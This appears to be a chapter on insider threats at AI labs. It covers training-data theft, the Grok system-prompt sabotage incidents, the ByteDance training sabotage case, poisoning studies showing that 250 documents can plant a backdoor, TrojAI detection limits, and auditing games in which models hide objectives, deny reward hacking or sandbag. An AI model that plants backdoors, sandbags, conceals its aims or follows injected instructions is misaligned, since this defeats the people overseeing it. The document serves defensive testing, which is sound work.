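The Ding files were engineering documents, but training data poses many of the same problems. Many people need it. Engineers clean it, researchers sample it, contractors write and label examples, and evaluators check it for test questions. A lab can let researchers run a model without access to its weights, but people who judge data quality usually have to read the data.

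A small part of a dataset is also valuable by itself, whereas a tenth of a weights file does not give a thief a working model. Suppose a lab has paid experts $50 per answer for 50,000 written answers of 2 kilobytes each. A tenth of those answers cost the lab $250,000 and take up 10 megabytes, which is small enough for an email attachment.

Volume alarms help little with files this small. If each of the 14,000 pages in the Ding case took up 200 kilobytes, the collection would total 2.8 gigabytes, or about 8 megabytes a day over almost a year. Even under an egress limit of 0.1 megabytes a second, at which a 1-terabyte model would take months to transfer, an insider could send out all the pages in under eight hours.

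People who work with training data routinely filter, sample and reformat it, so reformatting is weak evidence of theft. A control that recognises only exact copies of whole files will miss a sample. The lab can make samples easier to detect by scattering invented records, called canaries, through the dataset. If one record in every 1,000 is a canary, a random sample of 5,000 records has a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). A sample of 500 has only a 39 per cent chance. The lab has to search outgoing files for the canaries and remove them from the dataset before training.

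### Choosing an alert threshold

An alert threshold is the amount of activity above which a system notifies an analyst. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff and counts the documents each person sends to outside accounts each day. On an ordinary day, 0.01 per cent of innocent staff send more than 100 documents, 0.2 per cent send more than 20 and 3 per cent send more than four. The table shows what happens when a thief takes 1,200 documents, roughly as many as Ding did, at three different speeds. All rates are invented for the example.

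| Alert above | False alarms a day | Theft over 10 working days (120 a day) | Over 50 days (24 a day) | Over 250 days (4.8 a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents | 0.2 | Flagged | Missed | Missed |
| 20 documents | 4 | Flagged | Flagged | Missed |
| 4 documents | 60 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

If the analysts can investigate ten alerts a day, they cannot use the lowest threshold, because it produces more than that. The middle threshold produces fewer than ten but misses the slowest theft. Changing the daily threshold only trades missed thefts for extra alerts, or the reverse, and nearly all the alerts will be false at any setting.

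Counting documents over a longer period helps catch slow thefts. Suppose the lab adds an alert for anyone who sends more than 200 documents in 60 working days, and 20 innocent people do so in each period. That adds one false alarm every three working days. The combined rules flag all three thefts, with few enough false alarms for the analysts to handle. However, the slowest thief passes 200 documents only on the 42nd working day, after taking about a sixth of the total.

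The 129 files Ding uploaded on the first day would have exceeded every daily threshold in the table. Lower thresholds might not have helped Google, because the alert works only if the system recognises the uploaded files as company documents. A lab should test file recognition and alert thresholds separately, then repeat the transfer at several speeds. It should set the thresholds from its own records of normal work, since a team that shares data with contractors every day will have a very different pattern from one that does not.

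### Allegations by xAI and OpenAI

Other AI companies have accused former staff of taking files. xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he took confidential material about its Grok models in July, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. xAI also claims that Li admitted taking files when it confronted him, and that it later found material he had not mentioned. OpenAI has claimed that a former employee sent more than 100 files to a personal account. Both are the companies' own accounts of disputes, whereas a jury heard and tested the evidence against Ding.

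If xAI's account is correct, Li copied the files shortly before he left, and a review of his last month might have detected it. The same review would have missed Ding's main series of uploads, which ended eight months before his last day at Google. Exit checks designed around last-minute copying would work poorly against someone who starts long before resigning.

xAI's claim about undisclosed material also resembles the Google interview. In both accounts the employee's own statement left out part of what he had taken. Asking someone to declare and delete files may have legal value, but it gives investigators little information about what is missing.

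The number of files in OpenAI's claim is so small that rules based on file counts could miss the transfer. Someone who sent 100 files evenly over ten working days would send ten a day, below the example's 20-document threshold, and the total would not trigger the 60-day rule either. Inspecting the files' contents or placing a canary among them would be more likely to catch it.

### A hidden recorder and wide internal access

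None of these controls applies when an insider records a conversation. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recorder. A routine physical search for such devices had found it about two days after someone placed it. The charge is an allegation, but the find is a rare public example of a scheduled check at an AI lab quickly catching a suspected insider act.

How quickly a sweep finds a recording device depends partly on luck. If a lab sweeps a room every seven days and never misses a device, one placed at a random time has a two in seven chance of being found within two days. The average wait is three and a half days and the longest is seven. One quick discovery therefore does not show how long another device would have stayed in place.

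A lab can test its sweeps for listening devices by planting a dummy. The control group marks the dummy, hides it in a meeting room and notes the time. The searchers pass if they find it at the next sweep and report it to the security team. This test is also a derived design. The dummy must have no working microphone, because a real recording could break the law and would expose the conversations the sweep is meant to protect. Repeating the test in different rooms would show whether the searchers cover the whole building or only the places where they expect to find a device.

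William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. This is one person's testimony about an earlier period, and OpenAI may have closed those gaps since. A lab can easily check for similar gaps by having the control group place a canary document in a restricted project, list every account with permission to open it and ask volunteers from unrelated teams to try. If a volunteer who is not on the list opens the document, the access controls have failed. If the list contains thousands of names, the controls may be working as configured, and the lab has to decide whether all those people need access.

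## Unauthorised changes to a system prompt: the Grok incidents

An insider can also harm a lab without taking anything, by changing the instructions a deployed model receives. This happened twice at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok replies publicly to users of the social network X. In February and May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without permission. This is prompt sabotage, an insider's unauthorised change to a system prompt to alter a model's behaviour. The term applies even if the insider meant well.

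### February and May 2025

In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. They found that its instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee who thought it would help had made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. He did not say when the employee had made it, so outsiders cannot tell how long it was live.

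Babuschkin also said that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt. That access exposed the change, but the company's process had let one person make it, and customers found it before the company did.

The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, taxes and television. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got an answer about South Africa. She told the Associated Press (in Newsday, 2025) that someone had evidently hard-coded the answer. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points.

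According to the same report, xAI fixed the problem that Wednesday, so the change was live for less than 21 hours. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* puts the duration at a few hours and adds that someone deleted many of the replies. xAI did not explain the incident until late on Thursday, in a statement reproduced in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. xAI said that the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts, but did not name the person or explain how they did it. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot has no record of who edited its prompt, so investigators should give such answers no weight.

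xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised extra checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

### What became of the remedies

Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok was using. It did not describe this as an unauthorised change. One of the old instructions was to speak bluntly and not worry about offending "people who are politically correct", as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports.

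The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full statement. It says staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. If "morning" means before noon, they took at least three hours to switch it off. A team working around the clock should have been on duty when the update went live, but xAI says staff first noticed the problem the next day. Either the team was not yet working as promised or it did not notice the answers overnight.

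xAI's statement also says that the company tests Grok's prompt and tools together before it releases changes. Those tests evidently did not stop this update, which changed code that ran before the prompt reached the model. Afterwards xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed the posts that had triggered the worst answers, and added more monitoring and checks before release.

Outsiders can directly check only one of the three remedies from May, the published prompts. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* found that xAI was still regularly releasing the prompts for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published none for their leading models. SourcePulse's software listing *grok-prompts* still included xAI's collection about a year after the company created it.

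xAI introduced extra review and 24-hour monitoring, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (August 2026), but both are internal, and without an audit or a published test, outsiders cannot tell how well they work. In February 2026, anonymous former employees told The Verge that xAI neglected safety, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr (2026), but their quoted remarks do not mention prompt controls. The May 2025 incident is the only unauthorised prompt change that IBTimes UK lists among Grok's earlier failures. This is weak evidence that no others followed, because a subtle change might never become public.

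### Why a prompt is an easy target

The February instruction was about ten words long. Because no data left the company, neither an egress limit nor a data loss prevention system would have triggered. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how a chatbot responds.

A change to the system prompt also takes effect for every user with the next answer, whereas altered training material has no effect until the model has learned from it.

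Many organisations also treat prompts as configuration, settings that staff can change while the software is running. Code changes usually go through review by a second engineer, automatic tests and a gradual release. Changes to settings often skip some of these steps because staff need to fix problems quickly. xAI said it had a review process for prompt changes in May, but someone could get round it. A written rule that two people must approve a prompt change does little unless the system blocks changes that only one person has approved.

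MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* recommends treating a prompt like a model, releasing it in stages and using measurements to decide when to withdraw it. If a new prompt reaches only 1 per cent of conversations in its first two hours and a check catches a fault in that time, the other 99 per cent never receive it. Staged release helps only if no single person can skip the stages.

### Sabotage from inside and injection from outside

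In a prompt injection attack, by contrast, the attacker puts hostile text in material the model processes, such as a web page, an email or a user's post, and needs no access to the company's systems. In August 2026, X users put false accusations against Musk and calls for his assassination in their profiles, then got Grok to repeat them in public replies. IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI but reported that Grok's output described the incident as a "prompt-injection glitch". It was a mild example, since the users only asked Grok to repeat the text.

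An unauthorised prompt change and hostile input can produce equally strange answers, but defenders can tell them apart by comparing the running prompt with the last approved version. If the two versions differ, the investigation should start with the people and software able to change the prompt. If they match, possible causes include hostile input and a change to the model.

A changed prompt can also make prompt injection easier. xAI said the instructions added in July led Grok to copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Users supplied the hostile text, but xAI's update had weakened Grok's resistance to it.

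### A test of prompt changes

The following test is a new design based on these incidents, not a documented practice at xAI or any other lab. An authorised tester tries to make a harmless, marked change to the prompt by several routes. Only test accounts receive the changed prompt, because even a harmless line could unexpectedly affect real users' answers. The control group keeps a copy of the approved prompt and can restore it at any time.

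The change has two parts. One is a meaningless string of characters, which tests whether anyone notices that the text has changed. The other tells the model to include an invented word whenever someone asks about an invented town, to test whether anyone notices the change in its answers.

| Route | What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Proposes the change with a vague reason, then tries to approve it alone | The system refuses. A second reviewer asks what the lines are for. |
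| Emergency | Uses the procedure for urgent fixes | A person on duty learns of the change immediately. It lapses unless a reviewer approves it within a fixed time. |
| Administrator | Edits the running prompt directly | An automatic comparison finds the difference and alerts someone other than the administrator. |
| Surrounding software | Adds the lines where the software assembles the prompt, leaving the approved file unchanged | The comparison still finds the difference. |

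The emergency route for changing a prompt without review needs its own test because a lab cannot close it. When a chatbot is posting abuse, staff may have to act before a reviewer is available. The lab can reduce the risk of misuse by letting one person restore the last approved prompt but requiring two people to add new text. Staff could then reverse a harmful change quickly without an exception to the review rule.

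The administrator's test checks whether an unauthorised change is detected after someone gets past the reviewer. A common method is to compare hashes of the approved prompt and the running one. A hash is a short code that changes if any character in the text changes. Prompts often contain variable details, such as the date or the user's name, so the lab has to compare only the fixed text this way and check separately that each variable part contains only what it should.

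The July update is the reason for the last row of the table. Comparing stored files would have missed instructions that other software added later, so the lab should compare the complete text immediately before it reaches the model.

In a behaviour check, the lab regularly puts a fixed set of questions to the model and looks for unexpected changes in the answers. The May change would have been easy to catch this way. If a change affects half of all answers, five random questions have a 97 per cent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.5⁵). The February change would have been harder to catch because it affected only a narrow topic. If a change affects one question in 1,000, a set of 200 random questions has an 18 per cent chance of including an affected one, and the lab would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. It should therefore choose questions on subjects that someone might want to manipulate,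 such as the company's owners, competitors and elections. The tester should not tell the people who write the questions about the invented town. They are not at fault if the check then misses it, but the miss shows how narrow a change can go undetected.

Testers also have to use each product as a customer would. xAI said that the May change affected the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, and that the July update affected only that bot. Testers who questioned another version of Grok would probably have found nothing wrong.

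The control group times the reversal from when a defender decides to restore the approved prompt until every test account receives it again. The measurement should include conversations that were already open, since some systems may keep using the altered prompt until a conversation ends. The defenders should then repeat the question about the invented town to confirm that the answer has returned to normal. The record should show who was able to reverse the change, because a quick result means little if it depended on one engineer being available.

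### When a senior executive orders the change

In the summer of 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning", according to WBUR (2025). Grok's answer then changed to "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's.

The New York Times tested for such shifts by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Some of the changes followed Musk's public complaints. Grok's business version, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. A lab can make the same comparison to find out how much of a model's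 behaviour comes from its prompt.

The company's leadership can decide how its product should behave, so these changes were not prompt sabotage. But users may not be able to tell an authorised change from an unauthorised one, and an engineer who receives an urgent request from the chief executive may not feel free to ask for a review.

A technical control can require the executive to request the change under their own name, with a written reason, and can stop anyone from releasing the new prompt alone, but it cannot determine whether the request is wise. The lab can also require behaviour checks before release and keep a log that nobody involved in the change can edit. Such a log would have let an auditor check Babuschkin's statement that Musk had no part in the February change.

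The second approval is weaker if the executive can dismiss the person giving it. Copies of the log should therefore go automatically to someone outside the executive's line of management, such as a board committee or an external auditor. If the executive owns the company and controls the board, even this may only create a record of the decision.

The lab can test the control by having a willing executive ask an engineer to add the marked lines by the next morning. The board or an outside body should authorise the test, as with tests of whether a chief executive can get access to model weights. The engineer passes by sending the request through the usual review. If the engineer makes the change directly, the finding should be about the system that allowed it, because a lab shouldn't rely on engineers having the courage to refuse the chief executive.

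### What publishing prompts can detect

Publishing prompts lets thousands of people look for problems with little effort from the company. In early July 2025, xAI instructed Grok in its public prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well supported. According to Czopek's list of sources, The Verge reported this on 7 July, the day before the worst antisemitic posts. A programmer interviewed by Fortune (2025) also linked the change in Grok's tone to the new prompt.

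Publishing a system prompt also lets outsiders examine fixes to it. xAI changed Grok 4's prompt and posted the new text after finding that the model was searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, considered the most relevant addition to be a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis".

However, readers can examine only the text that the company posts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, did not appear in the published prompt history. Outsiders had found a visible change that seemed to explain Grok's behaviour, while xAI blamed instructions they could not see. Both explanations may be partly right, but the published prompts were not enough to determine this.

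An insider who bypasses the review process would probably not update the public copy of the prompt either. In February 2025, before xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, users found the unauthorised instruction by questioning Grok. Questioning a model this way can reveal prompt text that the company never published, although the model may reproduce it inaccurately.

Other influences on a model's behaviour do not appear in its prompt. The Decoder reported that in April 2025 Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could have caused the difference. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that Grok 4's published prompt did not tell it to consult Musk's views either. Willison thought the model had probably inferred a connection from the facts that xAI built it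 and Musk owned xAI.

Publication can also be incomplete. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile apps since August 2024 and keeps a record of changes, but the Future of Life Institute notes that these prompts do not apply to customers who use the model through its programming interface. The published prompts also omit the descriptions of the tools the model can use. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, signatories should include the system prompt in a report on each model, but the report records the prompt at one date, so it cannot show later changes.

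Willison called xAI's manual process for updating its public prompts inadequate and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. An insider could then no longer choose whether to update the public copy. Automatic publication would have exposed the July instructions only if it had copied the full text sent to the model, including anything the surrounding software had added.

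## Sabotage of training: the ByteDance case and planted-flaw exercises

A lab can undo prompt sabotage in minutes by restoring the approved text. Tampering with training is harder to reverse, because it can waste weeks of work or leave a fault in the finished weights. One of the few public cases at an AI developer took place in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the people involved still disagree about much of it.

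### What happened at ByteDance

In August 2024, ByteDance dismissed Tian Keyu, a student who had interned there since 2021. In a notice to all staff that November, the company said he had attacked a research project's training runs in June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) reproduces the notice and cites company insiders, who said ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university and sued only after he repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern.

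By then, much larger claims were circulating online, including a rumour that the sabotage had caused more than $10 million in damage and affected over 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training (凤凰网科技, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). ByteDance called such figures "seriously exaggerated" (NDTV, *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*). It sued for a public apology and 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, roughly a tenth of the rumoured loss.

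A Beijing court accepted the case in November 2024. It later found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, but rejected ByteDance's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Reports differ on whether the 500,000 yuan includes the wages he had to forfeit. Tian said the sum equals his three years of pay plus some of the company's legal costs, and that he accepts it.

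Tian gave his own account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said another intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs, that the team had complained to its leader without result, and that he decided to do the same to the intern. He admitted interfering by hand about five times over about ten days, using a program that a GPT model had written for him. He denied wanting the computing power for himself.

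Former colleagues replied with a long document, which three people signed by name. They date the first faults to March 2024 and say the interference affected LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and Goku, a larger video-generation project. 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026) notes that these are one side's claims, which the original evidence and the courts would have to settle. The signatories had direct knowledge of the projects, but they are also the injured party. The company's notice describes two months of interference, which falls between the two accounts.

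Even the mildest version of events involves a failure of access controls, because an intern could interrupt a colleague's training runs. By his own account, he did so several times before anyone stopped him.

### Why sabotage looks like ordinary failure

Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Chips overheat, data files get corrupted, and a setting that worked on a small model makes a larger one unstable. If a few machines among hundreds malfunction, engineers first have to work out whether the hardware, data, settings or code is responsible. Sabotage is one more possible cause, and probably nobody wants to suspect a colleague of it.

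According to the colleagues' account, the LlamaGen team fixed such a problem without understanding it. Training kept stalling until one of the project's authors downloaded a fresh copy of a published language model that the project relied on. The team found out only later that someone had altered the copy in its shared folder. Comparing that copy's hash with the published hash would have exposed the alteration in minutes.

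The colleagues say that on Goku, training error would suddenly jump, runs would stop, and the same code would work one day and fail the next. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the cause. On 30 July 2024, a team member investigating a failed run happened to find altered data-loading code on one machine. According to 凤凰网科技, the login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own folder.

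Intermittent faults are especially hard to trace because an irrelevant repair can appear to work. Suppose a hidden change ruins one run in five. An engineer adjusts an unrelated setting and then sees three good runs in a row. That would happen about half the time anyway (0.8³ = 0.51). The engineer would need 14 good runs in a row to bring this chance below 5 per cent, and each run may take hours on expensive machines.

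The colleagues also say that Tian took part in the debugging discussions. If so, someone who knew the cause could have influenced which explanations the team tried first. Engineers investigating a failed run have no suspects, so they invite everyone who might help, whereas a security team investigating a stolen file would normally keep suspects out of its discussions.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because performance tests reveal it. The ByteDance accounts suggest that identifying the cause can be harder, since the engineers noticed the failures quickly but needed weeks or months to learn that a person had caused them. With subversion, engineers may have nothing to investigate, because the model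 works normally until a particular word or situation triggers the planted behaviour.

### How little tampering can suffice

The usual way to plant such behaviour is to poison the training data by adding examples that teach the model to react to a trigger. Researchers call the result a backdoor or a trojan. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how many examples this takes. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

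*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch. Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make the model produce nonsense after a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

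Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, larger datasets mainly make the poison harder to find. If 250 poisoned documents were hidden among a billion, a reviewer who read a million at random would have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing even one. To have a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to read about 12 million, and would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

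The result may not apply to more complex backdoors. Producing nonsense is a simple, easily measured behaviour, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly unsafe code or drop its safeguards may need more examples. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than those the leading labs now sell, and it is unknown whether the number of examples needed stays constant at their scale. Banerjee and Aarne cite separate work on 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. That supports the general concern but does not confirm the figure of 250.

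An outsider also has to get the documents into the dataset, which is possible because labs collect text from the public internet. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put hostile text in public code repositories in 2025, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a way around its own safeguards from it. But an outsider has to guess what the lab will collect and which documents its filters will remove. An employee who prepares training data can add documents much more directly, so a lab needs to know who added each file as well as what it contains.

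### What TrojAI found about detecting triggers

A lab that misses the poisoned data might still find the backdoor in the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, tested this for several years in a programme called TrojAI. The programme began in 2020 with detecting backdoors, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to removing them. Evaluators planted triggers in models for tasks such as image recognition and text classification, and research teams submitted software to find them. As in the DARPA experiment, the evaluators kept the test models away from the people who built the detectors.

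*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trigger become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew.

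Neither method offers much reassurance about today's largest language models. Reese and colleagues call detection in these models an unsolved problem and consider the traditional methods obsolete for them, partly because a model can receive so many different texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 125 trillion three-fragment triggers, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. Trigger inversion does not have to try them all, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or a turn in a conversation, which no list of phrases would contain.

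The teams also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker can exploit that mistake much like a deliberate backdoor. Such "natural" trojans complicate insider investigations, because a strange reaction to a particular input does not prove that someone tampered with the model. The lab would need evidence from its data and access records before it suspected anyone.

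Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. Reese and colleagues report that the available methods reduce the threat, but defenders still cannot confirm that a model is clean. If a lab discovers poisoned data after training, it may be safer to return to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) from before the poisoned data was introduced. The lab can do this only if it kept that checkpoint and knows when the poisoning began.

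TrojAI deliberately took the position of a customer who receives a finished model and knows little about its training. A lab testing for insiders has the data, the code and a history of who changed them. Because the programme was pessimistic about scanning finished models, the lab has reason to put more effort into checking those records.

### Exercises with a planted flaw

In a planted-flaw exercise, one team hides a defect in a model and other teams try to find it. The best-known example is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The game tested methods for examining models and its scenario had no insider, but examiners would face a similar task if an insider had subverted a model.

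The hidden objective concerned the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Marks and colleagues first trained a language model on invented documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these mistakes and to deny doing so when asked. The model also exploited other mistakes that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of scoring well and not just a list of habits.

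Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that had the model's weights and training data all found it. The fourth could only query the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, since its members may have been less lucky, but it is consistent with the reasoning about TrojAI. The training data contained documents that described the flaw, so anyone who could search the data had a good chance of finding them.

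A lab's own auditors could have the same access. An insider test should check that they do, and that they can search the training data without first asking the team that prepared it.

Later exercises made the task harder or automated it. In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic had AI agents play the same game. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Agents are useful for a first search because they are cheap to run repeatedly, but at these rates, one agent finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective.

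The UK AI Security Institute ran a different game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Its red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed worse on certain tests, and the blue team could not reliably identify which ones. Some of the altered models imitated a weaker model so well that questioning them revealed nothing unusual. Extra training on a single correct example restored a model's full performance, but it sometimes improved the unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove tampering.

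The second game is closer to a lab's real situation because it includes models with no planted flaw. Teams in the first game knew their model had a flaw and only had to identify it, whereas a lab normally doesn't know whether its model has one. An examiner who always reports a flaw would do well in the first game but badly in the second.

### A safe test of the training pipeline

Auditing games begin with a flaw already in the model, but a lab also needs to know whether an insider could put one there. The test below is a new design based on the ByteDance case and the research on poisoning, and no lab has documented using it. An authorised tester uses an ordinary researcher's account to make harmless, marked changes to a small training run. The run uses copies of the lab's normal tools but is isolated from real projects, and nobody will release the resulting model or use it to train another.

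| Marked change | Blocked | Noticed | Traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add records about an invented plant to an approved dataset | The dataset accepts no change without a second person's consent | A comparison with the approved version finds the extra records before training starts | The change history leads to the test account |
| On one machine, add a line to the data-loading code that only writes a marked message | The machine does not run code without an approved signature | A routine comparison finds the difference and a person receives the alert | Login and change records both lead to the test account |
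| Replace a saved checkpoint with a copy in which one number is slightly different | The training job does not resume from a file with the wrong hash | An engineer investigates the mismatch instead of restarting the job | Storage records lead to the test account |

As in other insider tests, blocking an attack does not count as detecting it. If a wrong hash stops a job, and the engineer on duty assumes the file was damaged and loads an older copy, nobody learns that a person was responsible. According to their colleagues, ByteDance's engineers did much the same when they replaced the altered language model and carried on.

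The altered code at ByteDance was on a single machine, so a review of the central repository might not have found it. Many labs review code carefully when it is added there, but engineers can often edit the copy on a machine they are using.

Tracing a change to an account does not always identify the person who made it. If several engineers share a login on a machine, investigators can at best use its records to narrow the change to a list of people. The tester should repeat the second change on such a machine, and the control group should record how many people the investigators could not rule out. If eight people remain, the exercise has found a problem with shared accounts, even if the investigators noticed the change immediately.

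A longer version of the test measures whether engineers consider sabotage. The control group prepares six failing runs, three with a planted change that makes them unstable and three with an ordinary fault such as a bad setting. The engineers investigate all six as they normally would, without knowing that some were tampered with. They pass if they find the three planted changes and do not blame anyone for the other three failures. For one of the planted changes, the tester can join the debugging meetings and suggest an innocent cause. The control group then checks whether the engineers compared the suggestion with records that the tester could not edit.

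This version takes up the engineers' time, and lost time was one of the main harms the ByteDance colleagues described. The control group should limit the hours engineers spend on each fault and tell them the cause when they reach the limit. The usual stop condition, suspicion of a real colleague, matters more here than in a test of file transfers, because a team that has lost weeks of work may already be looking for someone to blame.

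Finally, the lab can let the invented plant through and see whether its auditors find it in the finished model. It trains two small models, one on the marked data and one on clean data, and gives both to auditors who do not know which is which. If they find the plant only by searching the training data, the lab learns how much it depends on keeping that data. Afterwards the control group deletes both models and the marked dataset, and confirms that no other project copied them.

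### Proposals for government-led tests

Some researchers want governments to organise tests like these. Banerjee and Aarne recommend two-part exercises in which teams from US intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms try to poison frontier models. Miyazono, in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, proposes a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, run jointly by the US defence and commerce departments. A "sleeper agent" is a model with a hidden trigger. Miyazono bases the pilot on Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 US government exercise that revealed weak networks and poor coordination and led to the creation of the forerunner of US Cyber Command.

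In the pilot, red teams would try to poison training data in a "benign but detectable" way, get into the labs' systems and reach their weights. Blue teams would try to detect the poisoning and would advise the labs on network, physical and personnel security. The poisoning would start on day 60, a scheduled exercise would follow on day 150, and by day 180 the red teams would show the poisoning's effects on released models.

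The most obvious objection to Miyazono's proposal is its cost. He allots $140 million to 14 contracts for red and blue teams and $45 million to secure computing clusters, before any expansion into a programme costing billions. He argues for public money on the grounds that each lab would otherwise have to build the same tools with too few specialists. His claim that there are no known strategies for detecting, preventing or mitigating the attack is too strong, since detection worked on some kinds of model in TrojAI, but it is close to what Reese and colleagues conclude about large language models. A lab can make the hash comparisons and access checks described above for a tiny fraction of the sum, so the case for a national programme rests mainly on the harder research.

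Secrecy is a more awkward problem. A detailed account of a successful poisoning would help the next attacker, and the labs would not want competitors to read about their weaknesses. Miyazono therefore proposes classifying the first full analyses and releasing summaries a month later. But an engineer at another lab may need the details that a summary omits. Banerjee and Aarne suggest a centre through which companies and security agencies would share information about threats. This could help if the engineers who run the training have permission to read it. The labs would also have to let government testers into closely guarded systems, and some labs may doubt that an intelligence agency would report every weakness it found.

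The pilot might also not be realistic enough, because the defenders would have advance warning, as in a joint replay, and poison designed to be detectable is easier to find than a real attacker's. Four months may also be too short for poisoned text to pass through collection, filtering and training into a released model. Poisoning models that the public uses is also risky, even when the added behaviour is meant to be harmless. An isolated run avoids that risk but tests a smaller model. Miyazono lists safety teams from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible defenders, so the organisers would have to make sure that no team helped to judge its own employer.

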